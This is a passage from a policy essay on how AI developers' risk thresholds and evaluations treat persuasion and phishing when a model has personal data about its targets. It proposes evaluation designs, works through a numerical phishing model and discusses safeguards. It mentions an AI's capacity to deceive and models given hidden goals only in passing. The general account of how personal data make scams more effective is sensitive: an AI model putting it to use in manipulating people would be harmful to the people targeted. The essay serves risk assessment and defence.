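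Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The threshold for misaligned AI depends on access as well as ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive people. A similar threshold for manipulation could combine persuasive skill with access to personal records.

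The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering information about the target. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and defines such manipulation to include personalised targeting. But it leaves test design largely to the companies, so it doesn't specify how much data a model should receive. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, discusses manipulation but sets no thresholds.

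Fraud usually comes under cybersecurity in threat models, if it appears at all. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. The common elements include the attacker's skill, new strategies, undiscovered software flaws and full automation, but not information about the people under attack. Meta has a threshold based on cost, for AI that can run long scams from start to finish for much less than such services cost on the black market. Google's cyber tests cover reconnaissance (finding information and using it in an attack), but they don't measure how much more effective an attack becomes with personal data.

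### What a test without data can miss

In the policy game, o3 persuaded the bot far more often when it was shown what the bot knew and wanted than when it had to find out. A company that ran only the second version would have concluded that o3 was bad at the task. This is an extreme case, and the gains with human targets were smaller and less certain. But a company that never gives a model relevant data in its tests won't know which other tasks show such a large gain.

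The data available to a model can also change after the tests. Suppose a company finds in January that its assistant writes unremarkable phishing emails to strangers. In June it lets the assistant read users' email and remember past conversations. The same underlying model would get the same score on the January test. But a criminal who takes over someone's account could now have the assistant write to that person's colleagues about projects they share, the kind of detail that made American workers more likely to say they would click.

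Google's rules for repeating an assessment might not catch this. Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable. It decides by looking at factors such as the model's size, the types of input it handles and its benchmark scores. Connecting the same model to a mailbox changes none of these. Google also says it considers what its models have access to and monitors incidents after release, so its staff might well notice the problem. But to reassess the model under these rules, they would have to count a new source of data as a new capability.

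If the danger depends on data, the company can also guard against it by blocking the model's access to old emails, without limiting its writing ability. If the model is dangerous without any data, the company has to restrict the model itself, which also affects people who use it to write speeches or charity appeals.

But restricting data works only when the company controls it. A fraudster with a stolen customer database can give it to any model that accepts text, and nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

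Tracking only access wouldn't show a company which records matter. A list of everything its assistant can read is still worth having, and is much easier to produce than a measure of how well the model uses data. But one message about a bereavement might add a lot to a fraudulent appeal for money, even if ten years of calendar entries add nothing. A company that treated all access as equally dangerous would block many useful products and might still overlook that message.

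### Why a separate measure may be unnecessary

The main argument against tracking information use is that personal data have usually added little in persuasion experiments. In the large UK experiments, personal data added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. If a company treated a 20-point effect as dangerous, a difference that small would hardly ever change its decision.

However, none of those experiments tested an assistant with access to years of someone's messages. That is worth testing, though the lack of evidence is no reason to expect an alarming result.

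Cost and throughput may also explain more of the danger than how well AI uses information. AI lost its lead over elite debaters when researchers slowed it to a human pace, and much of the threat from deanonymization comes from its falling cost. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that large volumes of AI messages make it harder to keep online information reliable, even if each message is only modestly persuasive. A threat model that included the number of messages and the cost of each would capture much of this risk without measuring how well AI uses information.

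But it would treat a gang with a stolen customer database the same as a gang with only a list of addresses. Data also matters more when AI is cheap, because it becomes worthwhile to read records that nobody would have paid a person to read. Cheap AI, in turn, matters more when there are records for it to read.

A more fundamental objection is that companies should measure results, such as whether people change their minds, hand over money or click on a link. If an AI uses information well, the results should show it, so a separate score for information use would add nothing. Gausen similarly notes that automated tests can detect a persuasive argument in a model's reply but can't show how it will affect a particular person. The effect depends on who the person is and what they already thought, so AISI's team prefers randomised trials with people.

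This objection is right about what to measure, and it is a good argument against a separate score, but it doesn't justify testing without data. A test measures how well a model uses information only if the model has some to use, and in Google's tests the model apparently had only what participants told it.

Ratios can also be misleading. Suppose personal data raise the click rate for one scam from 0.1% to 0.4%, and for another from 10% to 12%. The first rate quadruples and the second rises by a fifth, but in 10,000 emails the data add 30 clicks to the first scam and 200 to the second. Information-use efficiency has the same problem, since a system that gets 90% of a trivial benefit is efficient but harmless. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI suggested a ratio in its beta framework, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key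 hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure for unknown reasons.

Efficiency still helps predict what could happen next. If a company knows that its model misses most of the signal in some data, as the frontier models did in the AISI conversation game, it should expect a later model to do much better with the same data.

So companies have good reason to run their tests with personal data and to estimate efficiency when they forecast risk, but much less reason to set a threshold for efficiency itself.

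### A test that companies could run

A workable test could use volunteers who agree to share a long record about themselves, such as a year of conversations with a chatbot. A persuader would then try to change their view of a policy, and researchers would measure their opinions before and after. Each persuader would receive a randomly chosen amount of data:

- nothing
- six basic facts
- a one-page summary of the record
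- the whole record
- an invented record of similar length, as a control

Unlike in the debates with GPT-4, each model should get the same instructions in every group, including one to use anything relevant it knows about the person. The invented record shows whether the model benefits from true information or just from having something personal to mention. It also avoids revealing one volunteer's secrets to another.

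The company could run the AI groups first, because they cost little. If the model does no better with the true record than with the invented one, the company may not need the more expensive comparison with people. It should include a fine-tuned model at this stage, especially if it plans to release the weights, because a general-purpose model may leave much of the signal unused.

If the data help the model, skilled human persuaders should work from the same records. Some could have ten minutes to read each record and others several hours, which would show whether people lack the ability to use the records or only the time. Researchers should also test the AI twice, once without limits and once with replies as short and slow as the human ones. If the AI still gains more from the data than people do with those limits, that advantage can't come only from writing more.

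The company should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose opinions are measured from 0 to 100 and, after adjusting for people's starting views, have a standard deviation of 15 points. The company would then need about 1,800 conversations in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the AI's gain and the human gain. At 14 minutes each, the conversations in the two human groups would take about 840 hours, plus reading time. The company would need somewhat more conversations if a few persuaders held most of them, since those persuaders' individual talents would affect the result. Detecting a half-point difference would take 16 times as many conversations, which is too many for a routine test.

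A cheaper option is to give the model personal data in an existing test. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, about 3,400 people talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate them. If the model had received a profile of each person in half of the conversations, the researchers could have measured the effect on a yes-or-no outcome to within about 3.4 percentage points, with all topics and countries combined. That would be precise enough to detect a large effect of personal data, but not one as small as in the UK experiments.

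The company should also act on the test's result. If the whole record increases the model's persuasiveness by more than the agreed amount, the company could require a new assessment whenever it connects a model to records of that kind, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Where data would enter a risk estimate

Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds that treat a model as either safe or dangerous, and propose estimating probabilities with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. In their sketch for phishing, AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others.

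They divide AI's contribution to phishing into realistic content, targeting and personalization, and automation, and also consider the volume of attacks. Targeting and personalization covers both collecting data about people and using it. These should be separate variables, because a leaked database changes what data attackers can collect, while a better model changes how well they can use it.

An invented example shows why. A gang sends 10,000 emails a day and has useful data on 20% of its targets. When it has data, half of the emails its AI writes fit the target. People click on 20% of the emails that fit and 5% of the others. A filter blocks half of all emails.

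The chance that an email fits is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The chance of a click on a delivered email is therefore:

*0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065*

Since the filter lets 5,000 emails through, the gang gets 325 clicks a day.

| What changes | Clicks a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 325 |
| The AI always uses data well | 400 |
| The gang has useful data on everyone | 625 |
| The AI always uses data well, and the gang has data on everyone | 1,000 |
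| The gang sends ten times as many emails | 3,250 |
| The filter blocks 90% of emails, not 50% | 65 |

Better use of data adds 75 clicks when the gang has data on a fifth of its targets, but 375 when it has data on all of them. A company that gives a model little data when testing it could therefore greatly underestimate how much a better model would help a well-informed gang. But sending ten times as many emails adds far more clicks than either change, which supports the sceptics' view that volume may matter most.

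Investigators can also use the network to infer the likely cause of a successful attack. Only 10% of the delivered emails are well personalized, but they produce 31% of the clicks (0.02 ÷ 0.065). An investigator who knows only that an attack succeeded should therefore raise the probability that the email was well personalized from 10% to 31%.

Personalization might also help emails get past the filter. Jackson and colleagues suggest measuring how much accuracy defences lose against highly personalized messages. If the filter in the example blocked only 10% of the emails that fit, but still blocked half of the others, the gang would get 405 clicks a day instead of 325.

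Real numbers to put in such a threat model are hard to find. As evidence on targeting and personalization, Jackson and colleagues cite the email trial by Heiding and colleagues, which didn't isolate the effect of personalization. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which an automated tool got click rates of 30% to 66%. The tool selected people who were likely to fall for a message and also wrote about topics from their social media posts, so its success doesn't show how much the personalized writing contributed.

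Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and suggest using expert opinion where data are scarce. Their own networks are small illustrations. Even so, a network would make the experts' guesses visible and show which matter most. In the example, it would be more useful to know whether the gang can send 100,000 emails than whether its AI uses data well 50% or 60% of the time.

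### Matching safeguards to causes

If the harm comes from a system's use of data, companies should limit which data an AI system can access. An assistant could open only the records it needs for the current task, and keep what it knows about a user's health out of conversations about shopping. Companies would also have to protect the records. Google recommends the lowest security level in its framework for the weights of a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. If a model is dangerous mainly when combined with users' histories, a thief who steals only the weights gets only part of what makes it dangerous, and the histories may need stronger protection than the weights.

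When the harm comes from volume, restricting personal data does little, and limits on the number and length of messages make more sense. Attackers can easily evade a limit on each account by opening more accounts, so providers should also verify that each account belongs to a real person or organisation. Google already lists user verification among the safeguards for models that reach its misuse thresholds. For open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers, email providers, phone networks and social media platforms have to set the limits. Limits on length also inconvenience honest users, who often want a long and detailed answer.

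If the problem is that AI has made an attack cheap, a higher price could deter people who have little to gain. The man who would pay $20 to find out which neighbour criticised him online would give up if the search cost $50. Price is a much weaker barrier to fraud. In Heiding and colleagues' middle scenario, phishing would stay profitable until the fee came close to $1.72 per email, and hardly any honest user would pay that much to send one.

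Legal barriers work best against organisations that the authorities can find and punish, such as data brokers and employers. A ban on identifying anonymous users in bulk would probably stop most companies from doing it, though not a criminal gang abroad. It could also stop a government agency rich enough to ignore the cost, but only if the law applied to the agency and courts could enforce it.

### Defenders can use the same advantage

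Defenders often have information that attackers lack. A company's security software could compare a payment request with years of genuine correspondence and detect that the finance director has never asked for a transfer by email, or that a supplier's bank details have changed. An employee could check this too, but wouldn't have time to search the archive for every message. If AI gets more out of the same records than people do, it could help the company as well as the fraudster.

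Strict limits on data would take this advantage away, since software that can't read old messages can't compare new ones with them. One solution is to separate permission to read from permission to act. A fraud filter needs to read the archive, but it never needs to write to anyone. If it has no permission to send email, an attacker who took control of it couldn't use it to send personalized messages. The attacker might still steal the archive through it, so the filter would need good security.

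Jackson and colleagues cite AI systems that detected phishing with up to 98.9% accuracy, although attackers can fool them with deliberately altered messages. They also describe a tool that recognised requests for phishing emails with an average accuracy of 94%, which could stop a language model from writing the emails. Neither figure measures how much a defender gains from an archive of past correspondence. Researchers could measure this by giving a filter each message alone, then with a month of earlier messages, then with several years' worth, and counting the frauds it catches and its false alarms each time.

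Individuals could similarly use AI to check what they are about to reveal. Most people are bad at foreseeing what others can infer from a post, and an assistant could warn a woman that her new post, together with three old ones, identifies her employer. But to do that, it would have to read all her old posts and know where she works.
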